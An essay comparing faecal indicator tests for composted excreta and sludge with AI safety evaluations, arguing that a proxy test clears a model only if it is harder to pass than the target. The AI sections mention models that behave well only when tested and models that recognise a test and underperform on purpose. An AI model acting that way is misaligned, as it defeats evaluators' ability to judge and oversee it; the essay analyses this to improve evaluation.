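# Certifying safety with indicator organisms, and what sanitation practice suggests for AI safety tests

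## What an indicator test and an AI safety test each claim

An indicator organism is a microbe that laboratories count in place of the ones that make people ill. It is usually harmless and easy to grow, and sanitation engineers use it to judge whether water is contaminated or whether treatment has made human waste safe to handle. *Microbiological risk assessment* (2016), from the Dutch water research institute KWR, dates the idea to the early 1900s and gives the reasoning behind it: if no indicators of faecal contamination are present, no faecal pathogens are present.

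Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) reason in a similar way when they declare a model safe to release. They run the tests that are practical, and then they, a regulator, or a customer draw conclusions about failures that the tests never produced. People in both fields certify a hard case using results from an easier one. Sanitation engineers have done this for much longer, have sometimes been badly wrong, and have rules about when to trust the inference.

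### From excreta to fertiliser

People put human excreta on fields because they contain nutrients that crops need. In a town with sewers, a treatment plant separates the solids, called sewage sludge, from the wastewater. Sludge treated for use on land is usually called biosolids. Where there are no sewers, workers empty pit latrines and septic tanks, and a plant dries and composts the contents. The World Health Organization's manual *Sanitation Safety Planning* (2022) includes a worked example of such a plant, which piles up dewatered faecal sludge with organic solid waste and relies on the heat of the pile to kill the pathogens. In a tiger worm toilet, a smaller system, composting worms turn the faeces into compost inside the toilet.

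*Hazards from Pathogenic Microorganisms in Land-Disposed Sewage Sludge*, by Straub, Pepper and Gerba, sorts the pathogens of concern into bacteria, viruses, protozoa and helminths. The bacteria include *Salmonella*, which causes typhoid and much food poisoning. The enteric (intestinal) viruses include rotavirus and poliovirus. Protozoa are single-celled parasites such as *Cryptosporidium*, which causes outbreaks of diarrhoea through drinking water. Helminths are parasitic worms.

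The most important helminth here is *Ascaris*, the large intestinal roundworm. A female grows 20 to 35 centimetres long in the gut and releases eggs, which leave the body in faeces and infect people who swallow them. Badekar, Sioné and colleagues (2026), who study worm-based toilets, put the number of people infected at about 1.2 billion.

*Ascaris* eggs can do harm only if they are viable, meaning alive and able to develop, and they are hard to kill. *Basic Information*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guide for companies seeking approval of new treatment processes, explains that the eggs' thick shells resist the stresses of treatment, especially chemical ones. EPA therefore prefers these eggs for judging a treatment. Badekar and colleagues call *Ascaris* a conservative indicator, on the reasoning that a process harsh enough to kill the eggs has very probably killed everything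 else.

### Why laboratories count coliforms instead

Most US routes to approval don't require a treatment plant to count parasite eggs. Counting eggs or viruses is expensive, and a laboratory also has to find out whether each egg is alive. Plants therefore routinely test for faecal coliforms instead.

A faecal coliform is defined by a laboratory procedure, as any bacterium that ferments lactose into acid and gas at 44.5°C within 24 hours. Most belong to the genera *Escherichia* (which includes *E. coli*) and *Klebsiella*, and most live harmlessly in the gut. EPA chose them for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to kill. Their numbers are proportional to the amount of faecal waste, they are abundant, and they are easier to quantify than pathogens and less risky for laboratory staff to handle.

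EPA chose its other organisms for different reasons. It included *Salmonella* mainly because coliform counts can mislead when composters mix sludge with wood chips and sawdust. Some species of *Klebsiella* live on wood and can raise the coliform count for reasons unrelated to faeces. *Salmonella* avoids this problem, and it is common enough in raw sludge that its disappearance is usually informative. EPA included enteric viruses because infected people shed them in large numbers and because they withstand heat and acid, so conditions that destroy them should destroy most other viruses and bacteria. It included helminth eggs because their shells make them hard to destroy.

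The last two arguments infer that weaker organisms are probably dead because a tougher one is. Coliforms are easier to kill than eggs, so inferring that the eggs are dead because the coliforms are requires some further fact.

### Log reductions and limits

Engineers measure killing in logs. One log is a tenfold fall in number, so two log is 99% and three log is 99.9%. As a formula:

log reduction = log₁₀ (number before ÷ number after)

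If treatment cuts the viable *Ascaris* eggs in sludge from 100 per gram to one, the reduction is log₁₀ (100 ÷ 1) = 2, or two log. The treatment has killed 99% of the eggs, but the sludge still has four times as many viable eggs as the United States allows in its better grade.

That grade is Class A, in which, as the National Research Council explained in *Biosolids Applied to Land* (2002), pathogens are below detectable concentrations. Class B sludge still contains some and carries limits on land use. Under the federal regulation *Operational standards—pathogens and vector attraction reduction*, any sludge that a producer sells or gives away in a bag, or that goes in bulk onto a lawn or home garden, has to be Class A. The numbers are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Pathogens*:

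| Organism | Class A limit (dry solids) | When the operator must count it |
|---|---|---|
| Faecal coliforms | Fewer than 1,000 MPN per gram | Always, unless counting *Salmonella* instead |
| *Salmonella* | Fewer than 3 MPN per 4 grams | Always, unless counting faecal coliforms instead |
| Enteric viruses | Fewer than 1 PFU per 4 grams | Only under Alternatives 3 and 4 |
| Viable helminth eggs | Fewer than 1 per 4 grams | Only under Alternatives 3 and 4 |

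MPN stands for most probable number, an estimate based on how many tubes in a series show growth. A PFU, or plaque-forming unit, is one visible patch of damage that a virus makes in a layer of cells.

The six "Alternatives" are different ways to reach the same grade, and all of them require a count of coliforms or *Salmonella*. Under Alternatives 1, 2, 5 and 6, the operator must also show that the sludge went through a specified treatment, such as a set temperature for a set time, but doesn't have to count viruses or eggs. Alternative 3 is for treatments that match none of the approved ones. The operator tests the raw sludge for viruses and eggs. If it contains fewer than one viable egg per four grams, it counts as Class A for eggs until the next round of monitoring. Otherwise, the operator must show that treatment brings the number below the limit and record the operating conditions that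 achieved this. After that, staying within those conditions is enough. Alternative 4 is for stockpiles of unknown history, and the operator tests the finished material for viruses and eggs as well as coliforms or *Salmonella*.

EPA discourages Alternatives 3 and 4, which involve looking for the actual pathogens, except under certain site-specific conditions. Its Pathogen Equivalency Committee, whose specialists review new processes, holds that without a defined treatment, the absence of a few organisms is not reliable evidence about the others. Worm eggs pose a second problem because worm infections have become rarer in the United States, and raw sludge there often has too few eggs to measure. Finding none after treatment may only mean that there were none before, and EPA no longer accepts the absence of eggs in treated sludge as a sign that the treatment was adequate.

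The international limit for eggs is looser. For treated faeces and faecal sludge, WHO's *The concept of exposure reduction in the use of excreta and greywater* (2020) has a limit of fewer than one helminth egg per gram of total solids, alongside fewer than 1,000 *E. coli* per gram. The guidance note's table doesn't specify whether the egg must be alive. Badekar and colleagues interpret the WHO limit as one viable egg per gram, which is sensible because dead eggs can't infect anyone.

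The two sets of limits also have different foundations. The American ones are operational standards, as the National Academies noted in *Evaluation of EPA's Approach to Setting Pathogen Standards*. EPA chose concentrations it did not expect to cause harm, rather than deriving them from a calculated risk of disease. WHO starts from a health target, a loss of no more than one millionth of a year of healthy life per person per year. From that target it derives an eight-log reduction from fresh faeces, spread over treatment, handling and time in the field.

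### What one count can support

Suppose a laboratory finds 400 faecal coliforms per gram in a finished compost, which is within the Class A limit. Someone could use that number as evidence that faeces were present, that the treatment worked, or that a given pathogen is absent. People easily confuse these claims, but they need quite different evidence. The National Academies' *Indicators for Waterborne Pathogens* (2004) makes the general point that the best indicator depends on its intended use.

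*Faeces were present.* Coliforms are best at showing this. For drinking water, *A review of microbial indicators of faecal contamination* (Farkas, Battersby and Allen, 2025) still rates *E. coli* as the most reliable indicator available. But coliforms also have sources other than faeces, such as the wood chips. According to WHO's guidance note, indicator bacteria can multiply in greywater (the water from sinks and washing) after contamination and make the risk look higher than it is, while in stored urine they die faster than the pathogens and make it look lower.

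*The treatment worked.* A final count of 400 per gram can't support this claim without the starting count. If the raw material had four million per gram, treatment achieved a four-log reduction. If it had 500, treatment reduced the count very little, but the compost still passes. For this reason, *Equivalency Criteria*, which EPA applies to new processes, treats reduction and final density separately. An applicant for the higher grade must show a reduction of at least three log in enteric viruses, two log in viable *Ascaris* eggs and three log in faecal coliforms, and must also show that the treated sludge is under the density limits. EPA also wants proof that the numbers fell because organisms were killed, not diluted.

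The coliform count is weakest as evidence that *a given pathogen is absent*, which is the claim that the person spreading the compost cares about. The worst known failures come from drinking water. OECD (2003) describes *Cryptosporidium* outbreaks in Milwaukee in 1993, with an estimated 400,000 cases, and in Las Vegas a year later, both in water that had met the standards for indicator bacteria. Farkas and colleagues report that the usual indicators persistently miss viruses and *Cryptosporidium*, and that some countries add hardier indicators, such as the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens*, to cover protozoa. Sludge has the same problem with worm eggs. Badekar and colleagues found live *Ascaris* eggs in compost from a toilet design with a good record on coliforms.

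Under the equivalency route, a US plant can certify sludge as Class A with a coliform count and no egg count because the applicant has already shown, with real eggs, that the process kills them when it runs within stated conditions. The plant then has to keep to those conditions, and the coliform count is a check on the product. The claim about eggs rests on the earlier experiment and on the process staying the same. Without both, a count of 400 coliforms per gram is compatible with almost any number of live eggs.

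### Tests of AI models

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce code and operate other software. Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations on it, giving it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring the results.

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as solve a set of chemistry problems or find a flaw in a piece of software. A behaviour test measures what a model does when it could do otherwise. For instance, a tester might ask for help with a fraud that the model is able to plan, and record whether it refuses. The two kinds of test can rank models in opposite orders. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2 and GPT-5, an early and a much later OpenAI model, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* GPT-5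 is better on any measure of skill, but a safety assessor may still judge it less safe because it could assist with weapon design and GPT-2 could not.

Above all, a safety certificate needs to rule out that a model behaves well in tests but harmfully outside them. This failure is the hardest to rule out, as the *Ascaris* egg is in sanitation. Most evaluations are proxy tests for it, because they don't directly produce the failure but people use their results as evidence about it.

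Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) and found that 170 looked only for predefined risks, using predefined triggers. Two could reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. A pass rate was the main or only result in 166. The reviewers warn against treating such scores as measures of harm in the world, since halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. Like a faecal coliform, a fixed list of prompts is cheap, safe to handle and easy to count, but none of those qualities shows whether a good score extends to the hardest failure.

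People draw fairly similar claims from AI safety tests and coliform counts. If a model helps with the fraud, it has a fault, and seeing that requires no theory of indicators. If it helped in 40% of trials before safety training and in 1% afterwards, the training changed that behaviour, at least on those prompts. Neither result shows that the model has no tendency to act differently once the testing stops.

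The analogy between treating sludge and training a model could fail. Coliforms and eggs in the same sludge are exposed to the same heat, so an experimenter can measure how fast each dies and work out what the loss of one implies about the other. It is much less clear what corresponds to the heat when a developer trains a model, or whether the faults that training removes easily have any steady relation to the ones it leaves behind. Eggs also don't change when someone counts them, whereas a model with the hardest failure by definition behaves differently when tested, so it passes the ordinary behaviour test just as a sound model would.

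In sanitation, passing the easy test is evidence about the hard case roughly when someone has measured both organisms under the same treatment, with enough of the hard one present at the start for its disappearance to be meaningful, and the plant still runs that treatment. A person certifying an AI model would have to meet those conditions or find others that justify the same inference.

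## Comparing how indicators and worm eggs survive the same treatment

A low coliform count is good evidence by itself that treatment has killed the worm eggs only if the eggs reliably die before the coliforms. The National Academies therefore list survival similar to or greater than the pathogen's as a desirable attribute of an indicator.

*Ascaris* eggs are usually ranked as the hardiest organisms, and *The inactivation of Ascaris suum eggs by short exposure to high temperatures* reports that they can survive up to seven years in soil. The ranking holds for most treatments, but in some toilets and compost heaps the eggs have disappeared while *E. coli* remained. It takes closer analysis to tell whether the eggs were actually less hardy in those cases.

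Most experiments use eggs of the pig roundworm, *Ascaris suum*, because they are easy to get from slaughtered pigs. Badekar and colleagues point out that the pig roundworm's genome shares more than 99% of its sequence with the human roundworm's, and that their eggs look identical under a light microscope.

### Worm digestion

The good reputation of tiger worm toilets rests on bacterial counts. Faecal coliforms fell by up to 98.6% in the earlier studies that Badekar and colleagues collect, and a recent meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) puts the reduction above 99%. A full-scale unit in Switzerland cut *E. coli* by 3.67 log, and a laboratory unit treating toilet flushwater cut it by 7.45 log, leaving about one bacterium in 28 million alive.

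According to *Bioconversion of cow manure through vermicomposting*, worms kill bacteria through digestive enzymes in their gut, antibacterial fluids they secrete, and competition for nutrients from the microbes they leave behind. The worms do seem to be responsible, since *Small-scale on-site treatment of fecal matter* found the lowest *E. coli* counts in the treatments with the most worms. These mechanisms probably wouldn't hurt a roundworm egg. The egg has a thick shell between it and the enzymes, and it doesn't feed, so competition for nutrients wouldn't affect it.

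Badekar and colleagues tested this with nine small copies of the toilet in 30-litre tubs, each with coconut fibre on top of gravel. Six tubs had about 500 grams of tiger worms and three had none. For four weeks they fed every tub 100 grams of pig faeces a day, containing 80 eggs per gram, roughly the level in a population where a quarter of people carry the parasite. That came to 200,000 eggs per tub. They then left the tubs alone, and after 6, 10 and 14 weeks they took apart two tubs with tiger worms and one without each time.

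The worms thrived, turning the faeces into compost and increasing their total weight by 20% in one tub and 26% in the other by week 14. The eggs survived too. The researchers recovered 72 to 79% of them from the tubs with worms and about the same share from the tubs without, and the counting method loses about a quarter of the eggs anyway. They tested 20 eggs from each layer with a dye that enters damaged eggs, and all were viable, including those from week 14. The compost held about 40 eggs per gram of dry weight, while the WHO limit is one.

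The worms moved the eggs around. In the tubs with worms, up to 21% of the eggs reached the gravel and a few left with the drainage water, while no eggs reached the gravel in the tubs without worms.

This is strong evidence about the eggs but weaker evidence about how they compare with coliforms, because nobody counted bacteria in these nine tubs. The comparison relies on separate studies, and some of the best bacterial results come from the liquid that drains out rather than from the compost. The dye shows only whether an egg's membrane is intact, and an egg killed by milder treatment might still keep the dye out. The team checked the dye only on eggs it had heated to 100°C.

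An older experiment also found that most eggs survived. In *Ascaris suum Egg Inactivation and Destruction by the Vermicomposting Worm, Eisenia foetida*, Bowman, Liotta and colleagues (2006) put eggs into potting soil with the same species of earthworm. After a week, 91.8% of the eggs were viable with earthworms present and 93% without. After six months with the earthworms, 77.2% were still viable.

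Some studies have found the opposite. In one that Badekar and colleagues review, a unit with worms lost 1.9 log of its *Ascaris* eggs within six days and a unit without worms lost 0.6 log, so the worms could account for at most 1.3 log. In another, worms and sludge together removed 80 to 90% of the eggs, but about 74% disappeared without worms. The 1.9-log result is the hardest to explain away, but the reviewers suspect that eggs may have left the samples without dying. In the reviewers' own tubs, worms carried eggs down into deeper layers, which a researcher might not sample. A third study reached fewer than one viable egg per gram, but its sludge had spent 30 days in ordinary composting before worms were added.

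Worm composting also rules out high heat, the treatment most likely to work. Bowman and colleagues note that the compost has to stay below 35°C to keep the worms alive, while US composting rules require 55°C to kill pathogens.

### Heat

The shell of a worm egg protects it from chemicals but not from heat. *Ascaris* eggs survive for one to four months in sludge and compost at 20 to 30°C, but only for a few hours to two weeks at 40 to 50°C, according to the literature reviewed in *Ascaris and Escherichia coli Inactivation in an Ecological Sanitation System in Port-au-Prince* (Berendes, Levy and colleagues, 2015). *Biostabilization of fecal sludge and tannery liming sludge* reports that heat also impairs the egg's ability to retain water, so a hot egg dries out faster. *E. coli* is normally more fragile than *Ascaris* eggs, and temperatures above 50°C can kill it within minutes to days.

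The compost that Berendes and colleagues tested in Haiti did not follow that pattern. It came from a site run by SOIL, a non-profit that collects faeces mixed with sugarcane husk from more than 200 toilets and piles the mixture into bins measuring three by six metres. Over about two weeks in the summer of 2012, the team sampled bins of different ages and finished compost up to 96 weeks old, rather than following one bin for a year. The centres of the bins stayed at 58°C or above for six months, but the corners were 10 to 20 degrees cooler.

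The eggs came from local people and were not added by researchers. About 10% were viable in the raw waste. The last viable egg, one of 200 examined, was found in a six-week-old bin, and samples from eight weeks onwards had none. *E. coli* was still detectable after that last viable egg, and disappeared at about 75 days according to the paper's results or 16 weeks according to its abstract.

Taken at face value, that would make *E. coli* an excellent indicator for this compost. An operator who waited until the *E. coli* was gone could be confident that the eggs had died weeks earlier.

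The comparison was uneven, though, because *E. coli* had to fall much further than the viable eggs to become undetectable. *E. coli* started at between one and ten million per gram, and the laboratory could detect it down to 142 per gram, a fall of four to five log. One egg in ten was viable at the start, and the team usually examined 100 to 200 eggs per sample, so viable eggs became undetectable after a fall of little more than one log. Even if both organisms died at the same rate, losing one log every two weeks, viable eggs would become undetectable in two or three weeks and *E. coli* in eight to ten.

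The Haitian data show which organism the laboratory stopped finding first, but not which one the heat killed faster. Berendes and colleagues write that there is little evidence from other studies that the two organisms survive for similar times, and they recommend that future evaluations keep testing for eggs. They also suspect that many eggs had already died in the warm collection barrels, which would explain why so few were viable at the start.

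In a compost trial in Kampala, Uganda, the indicator bacteria died off before the worm eggs, which is the usual order. Manga, Muoghalu and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Turning Frequency on the Survival of Fecal Indicator Microorganisms*, mixed dewatered faecal sludge with sawdust in six piles and turned them every 3, 7 or 14 days. Average pile temperatures peaked between 52 and 54°C, cooler than the centres of the Haitian bins. *E. coli* was gone after three to five weeks. *Enterococcus*, another group of gut bacteria that laboratories use as an indicator, took five to six weeks, and the eggs took eight to ten. The Ugandan ranking is more convincing than the Haitian one because the bacteria disappeared first despite starting at much higher numbers, with about 80 million *E. coli* per gram against 37 viable eggs.

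Even in these piles, a test that ended after a week would have suggested that *Salmonella* was hardier than the eggs, although the eggs outlasted it. In that first week, before the piles got hot, 39 to 52% of the eggs died. *Salmonella* fell by at most 0.16 log (about 31%) in three weeks in the piles that workers turned every 7 or 14 days. Then the piles heated up, and by day 35 *Salmonella* was undetectable while live eggs remained.

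The other ingredients in a compost heap also affect how long the eggs survive. *Inactivation of viable Ascaris eggs during faecal sludge co-composting* compared heaps containing market waste with heaps containing chicken feathers. The eggs lasted six to eight weeks with market waste and four with feathers. The study attributes the inactivation mainly to temperature over time, and partly to other microbes and ammonia.

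### Drying

Hiloweyn is a refugee camp in south-eastern Ethiopia, where the ground is in places too rocky to dig pit latrines easily. Some families there use urine-diverting dry toilets, which drain the urine away and drop the faeces into one of two vaults. When one vault is full, users close it and switch to the other. They add about a cup of ash after each visit, which dries the waste and makes it alkaline.

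In *An environmental evaluation of urine-diverting dry toilets in Hiloweyn Camp, Dollo Ado*, Brown, Murphy and colleagues (2024) followed 20 closed vaults for a year. They buried small mesh bags in the waste, each holding about 20,000 pig roundworm eggs, and retrieved one bag from each vault after 6, 9 and 12 months. They also counted the *E. coli* already in the waste. Conditions were harsh, with average temperatures between 32 and 36°C and a pH of about 9. The moisture content fell from 9% to 3%, compared with 67% in most of the Haitian bins.

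After six months the team found no viable eggs in any of the 20 vaults, a reduction of more than 2.8 log. Their method could not detect fewer than about eight eggs per gram, so they could not confirm that the waste met WHO's limit. *E. coli* survived longer. At the start, 30% of the toilets met the WHO guideline of fewer than 1,000 *E. coli* per gram. The share rose to 74% after six months, 89% after nine and 95% after twelve. On every visit from six months on, at least one toilet failed the *E. coli* guideline, but the team found no viable eggs in any of them.

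Brown and colleagues suspect that fresh *E. coli* got into the vaults. The vaults were not fully sealed, and something, probably rodents, had destroyed the temperature loggers inside. Rodents could easily have carried in faeces. The only toilet that failed at twelve months was also the only one missing its sample bag, so the team had tested loose waste from around the egg bag instead. They say some bacteria may have survived in small damp pockets, but they think recontamination is more likely.

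Bacteria can multiply in waste after treatment or be carried back in on a rodent's feet, whereas roundworm eggs cannot multiply outside a host. A high *E. coli* count late in storage may therefore be good evidence of gaps in the vault wall without indicating whether the eggs have survived.

The same team ran a laboratory experiment that avoids most of these complications. They added eggs and about 100 million *E. coli* per gram to two kinds of waste, sealed the containers and kept them at 34°C for 12 weeks. The first kind was waste from the camp toilets, moistened to 20% water, with a pH between 8 and 9. The second was biosolids from a treatment plant near Atlanta, with about 60% water and a pH just above 5. The table gives log reductions calculated from the mean counts.

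| Day | *E. coli* in toilet waste | Eggs in toilet waste | *E. coli* in biosolids | Eggs in biosolids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | More than 7 | Less than 0.1 |
| 14 | 5.9 | 0.6 | More than 7 | Less than 0.1 |
| 21 | 5.0 | 1.1 | More than 7 | 0.2 |
| 28 | 4.8 | 2.4 | More than 7 | 0.1 |
| 56 | 5.9 | At least 2.5 | More than 7 | 1.7 |
| 84 | 7.1 | At least 2.5 | More than 7 | 2.4 |

In the biosolids, *E. coli* was undetectable within a week, but more than three-quarters of the eggs were still alive at that point, and the number of live eggs took 12 weeks to fall by two log. Certifying the material as safe on day 7 from its *E. coli* count would have been a serious mistake.

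In the toilet waste, *E. coli* fell by almost five log in the first week and then stalled. For the next three weeks the average varied between 100 and about 1,300 per gram, with no clear trend. Over the same three weeks, the share of eggs still viable fell by a further two log, from about 40% to less than 1%, but the *E. coli* counts did not reflect this.

Every sample of toilet waste met the WHO guideline for *E. coli* by day 56, four weeks after the reduction in eggs had passed two log. But *E. coli* had fallen by more logs than the eggs at every point where the team could measure both. It seemed hardier mainly because there was so much more of it, as in Haiti. Rodents can't explain why it persisted for a month, because these containers were sealed. They are a better explanation for the camp, where some toilets still failed after six months or more, although the waste there was also much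 drier than in the laboratory.

### Ammonia and lime

The eggs in the biosolids survived far better than those in the toilet waste, even though the ammonia concentration around them was nearly seven times as high (683 milligrams per litre against 100). The difference in survival is probably due to chemistry.

Ammonia in water takes two forms. Ammonium (NH₄⁺) carries an electric charge and has trouble crossing membranes. Free ammonia (NH₃) has no charge, crosses them easily and is the form that kills. The balance between them depends on pH:

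share of free ammonia = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(9.3 − pH))

The 9.3 is the pH at which the two forms are equal at 25°C. About 14% of the ammonia is free at pH 8.5, compared with about 0.006% at pH 5.1. The toilet waste therefore had roughly 300 times as much free ammonia as the biosolids, despite having much less ammonia overall. Free ammonia harms bacteria too, but they are also vulnerable to conditions that the eggs can survive. Manga and colleagues suspect that mild acidity helped to kill *Salmonella* in their piles, and something similar may have killed the *E. coli* in the biosolids but not the eggs.

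The inner layer of a worm egg's shell is fatty and keeps out most dissolved chemicals, but it lets gases through because the developing worm needs oxygen. Free ammonia is a gas, so it can get in too.

Many Vietnamese farmers fertilise their fields with the contents of household latrines. The official guideline is six months of storage, but the gap between crops is three or four. In *Survival of Ascaris eggs and hygienic quality of human excreta*, Jensen, Phuc and colleagues (2009) tested whether the shorter period was enough and whether lime would speed up treatment. They collected half a tonne of excreta from 25 households near Hanoi, mixed it with shovels for an hour and made five heaps containing 0, 1, 3, 6 or 11% lime. In each heap they placed 24 mesh bags of about 20,000 worm eggs.

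Lime made almost no difference to how long the heaps took to reach 99% egg death. All five reached it between day 105 and day 117, although their starting pH ranged from 9.4 to 11.6. Eggs died faster in the heaps with more lime only during the first weeks.

Jensen and colleagues attribute this to ammonia. Lime raises the pH and converts ammonium into free ammonia, which kills eggs. But free ammonia also escapes into the air, so a heavily limed heap loses its supply early. The pH drops as the ammonia escapes, and after 133 days the five heaps were within one pH unit of each other. By their explanation, how well the eggs are killed depends on how much ammonia the excreta contain at the start, and most of that comes from urine. They warn against urine-diverting latrines for farmers who can store the waste for only three or four months.

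The explanation fits the curves, but the team did not test it directly. They took no nitrogen measurements before day 60, when the early difference between the heaps had mostly gone. The highest concentration they measured was 82 milligrams of nitrogen per kilogram. The researchers say this surprised them, because in earlier work on liquid sludge it took around 5,000 milligrams per litre to produce a similar effect. Heat was probably not the missing factor, because eggs died sooner in the middle of the unlimed heap, which reached only 38°C, than at the top, which reached 50.4°C.

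Lime can still work if there is enough to raise the pH above 12 and keep it there, which never happened in Hanoi. Brown and colleagues added lime to the Ethiopian toilet waste in another set of sealed bottles. With 2 or 5% lime, the pH stayed above 12 for at least four weeks, and the eggs fell by more than two log in the first seven days. With 0.5% lime, the pH reached 12 but was back below 9 within a week.

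That weakest dose ought to worry a certifier. It killed *E. coli* almost at once, cutting the count from about 100 million per gram to around 16 by the first measurement. A week later the eggs had fallen by only 0.2 log, so more than 60% were still alive, and they took as long to reach a two-log reduction as eggs in waste with no lime. A moment at high pH was enough to kill the bacteria, but the eggs had to be kept at high pH for longer.

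The evidence on urine is less consistent. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of pathogen reduction in onsite sanitation systems* pooled death rates from many experiments and found that *Ascaris* eggs and protozoa died faster in waste containing only faeces, while bacteria and viruses died faster when the waste also contained urine. The result for eggs is the reverse of what Jensen and colleagues predicted. Both could be right, because waste without urine also tends to be drier and users often add ash to it, and a pooled comparison cannot easily separate those effects. But the split between the groups makes a single ranking difficult, because diverting urine is associated with faster death for eggs and slower death for the bacteria used as their indicators.

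### Hardiness depends on the treatment

Which of two organisms survives longer, and by how much, depends on the treatment. *Ascaris* eggs are hardier than *E. coli* against worm digestion, and far hardier in warm, wet, acidic sludge. In dry alkaline waste the gap is much narrower, and an *E. coli* count may not meet its limit until after the eggs have gone. Changing the temperature alone can have a large effect. *State of the art of urine treatment technologies* describes an experiment that dried urine in alkaline wood ash. At 20°C all the bacteria were below detection within four days, while *Ascaris* eggs needed 325 days to fall by three log. At 42°C the eggs needed 9.2 days for the same reduction.

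A certifier cannot infer from an *E. coli* result alone whether worm eggs have survived. Counts were below 1,000 *E. coli* per gram both in the Atlanta biosolids on day 7, when nearly all the eggs were alive, and in the Ethiopian toilet waste on day 56, when no live eggs were detected. Certifiers can distinguish these cases only by counting both *E. coli* and eggs in material that went through the same treatment.

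The paired counts also need a common measure. The time each organism's count takes to fall by one or two log is much better than the time until its last detection, which depends on how fast the organism dies, how many there were at the start and how small a number the laboratory can detect.

### Correlations from the field

Paired experiments are slow, so a certifier might hope to use existing data instead. Researchers have measured indicators and pathogens side by side in rivers, lakes and treatment plants for decades, and their data may already show which indicators track which pathogens.

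Wu, Long and colleagues (2011), in *Are microbial indicators and pathogens correlated?*, gathered 540 such comparisons from studies published between 1970 and 2009. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how factors change the odds of an outcome, to find what made a correlation more likely. No single indicator was best overall, but several were more likely than the rest to correlate with pathogens, including total coliforms, *Clostridium perfringens* and coliphages (viruses that infect *E. coli*).

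But the most important factors were the number of samples and how many of them contained any pathogens. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the long argument over indicators comes from studies with too little data to settle it. This is a fair defence of indicators against some of their critics, since a small study with few positive samples will often miss a real relation. But it gives little assurance to someone certifying a batch, because even a weak correlation becomes statistically significant with enough samples, and many individual batches could still have a low indicator count and live pathogens.

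*Relationships between Microbial Indicators and Pathogens in Recreational Water Settings* (Korajkic, McMinn and Harwood, 2018), a later review of water used for swimming and boating, was less favorable to indicators. It examined 73 papers from 25 countries, which gave 126 observations. In 52 of these, the researchers did not report whether indicators and pathogens were related. They found a statistically significant relationship in 30 and no significant relationship in the other 44. The reviewers call the link between indicators and waterborne pathogens, especially viruses, "tenuous at best".

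Significant relationships between indicators and pathogens were typical after rain and at sites with recent faecal pollution. Fresh sewage carries both, so their numbers rise together. Once they are in the water, each kind of organism dies or settles at its own rate, and the relationship fades. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a shared source. It should be least reliable after treatment, which deliberately kills organisms and does so at different rates.

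Counting more indicators doesn't necessarily help either. *Comparative performance of activated sludge and waste stabilization ponds* found strong correlations among total coliforms, faecal coliforms and *E. coli* in full-scale Egyptian wastewater plants, but only moderate to low correlations between bacterial indicators and viruses. The strong correlations are close to inevitable because each of the three groups contains the next, so an operator learns little more from passing all three tests than from passing one.

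The recreational water review covered pathogenic bacteria, viruses, single-celled parasites and a yeast, but not worm eggs. There is no large body of field data on eggs in compost, so a certifier still needs the paired counts.

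## Deciding what an AI proxy test can rule out

Passing an *E. coli* test could not show that the Atlanta biosolids were free of worm eggs, but passing a worm egg test would almost certainly have ruled out *E. coli* too, because the egg test was harder to pass.

Likewise, passing a proxy test is evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous property only if the test is at least as hard to pass as the target, so that a model with the property would fail the test too. A test that is cheap and easy to run can still meet this condition.

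Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the condition matters:

odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × (share of faulty models that pass ÷ share of sound models that pass)

Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that 99% of sound models pass the test. A pass cuts the chance of a fault to about 1% if 5% of faulty models pass, but only to about 18.5% if 90% of them do.

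Failing that weaker test would be much more informative. Faulty models fail it ten times as often as sound ones (10% against 1%), so a failure raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 71%.

Nobody knows these shares for a model that behaves well only in tests, so a certifier needs another argument that the test is harder to pass than the target. That argument is much easier to make for capability tests than for behaviour tests.

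### Ruling out a project by one of its steps

In a capability test, testers count a model as safe if it fails the task. Suppose a harmful project requires someone to find the errors in a laboratory procedure. A model that can't find them can't carry out the whole project either, because a part of a task can't be harder than the whole. This ordering of difficulty follows from logic, so testers don't need a paired experiment to establish it. They can use a harmless procedure and score the answers quickly, without attempting any of the dangerous project.

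Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has also used an ordering of models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document published with the model to describe how it was tested, Anthropic concluded that the model could not automate AI research to the degree set out in its policy, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers. If the stronger model can't do the job, the weaker one presumably can't either. This inference depends on Sonnet 5 being weaker on every test, because a model that is weaker overall could still be better at the one skill the job needs.

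The logic is sound, but it is difficult to establish that a model cannot do the step. A tester observes only that the model did not do it, on that occasion and with that much help. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) collect cases where more help made a large difference:

- Schick and colleagues gave a model access to tools, and it scored 27.3% on a set of questions about time. A similar model without tools scored 3.9%, and a larger one scored 0.8%.
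- Yao and colleagues raised the success rate on an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24 from about 7% to as much as 74%. They did it with a scaffold, which is software around a model that organises its reasoning and can connect it to tools.
- Jiang and colleagues used a scaffold with OpenAI's o1-preview on machine-learning competition tasks. The share of its solutions that beat the median human rose from 13.6% to 59.1%.

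These models are now old, but the size of the gaps still matters. A tester who had stopped at a score of 7% on the puzzle might have ruled out any project that required solving it. Researchers often interpret such scores as a lower bound on what an agent can do, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note, but a certifier needs an upper bound to rule something out.

Testers can narrow the gap between what a model does in a test and what it can do by giving it more attempts, better tools and extra training on similar tasks. They can't close the gap completely, because someone may build a better scaffold after release, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

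The step may also be unnecessary. A test of whether a model can write malicious software from scratch rules out little if attackers can buy working software and only need help adapting it. The certifier has to show that every practical route to the harm requires the step. No test score can support that claim, because it is about the attackers' project rather than the model.

### When models master the step

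Once a model can do the tested step, the test can no longer clear the model. That result doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, since it may still be unable to do the other steps. The tester has to find a harder step that the model can't do, or stop claiming that the project is out of the model's reach.

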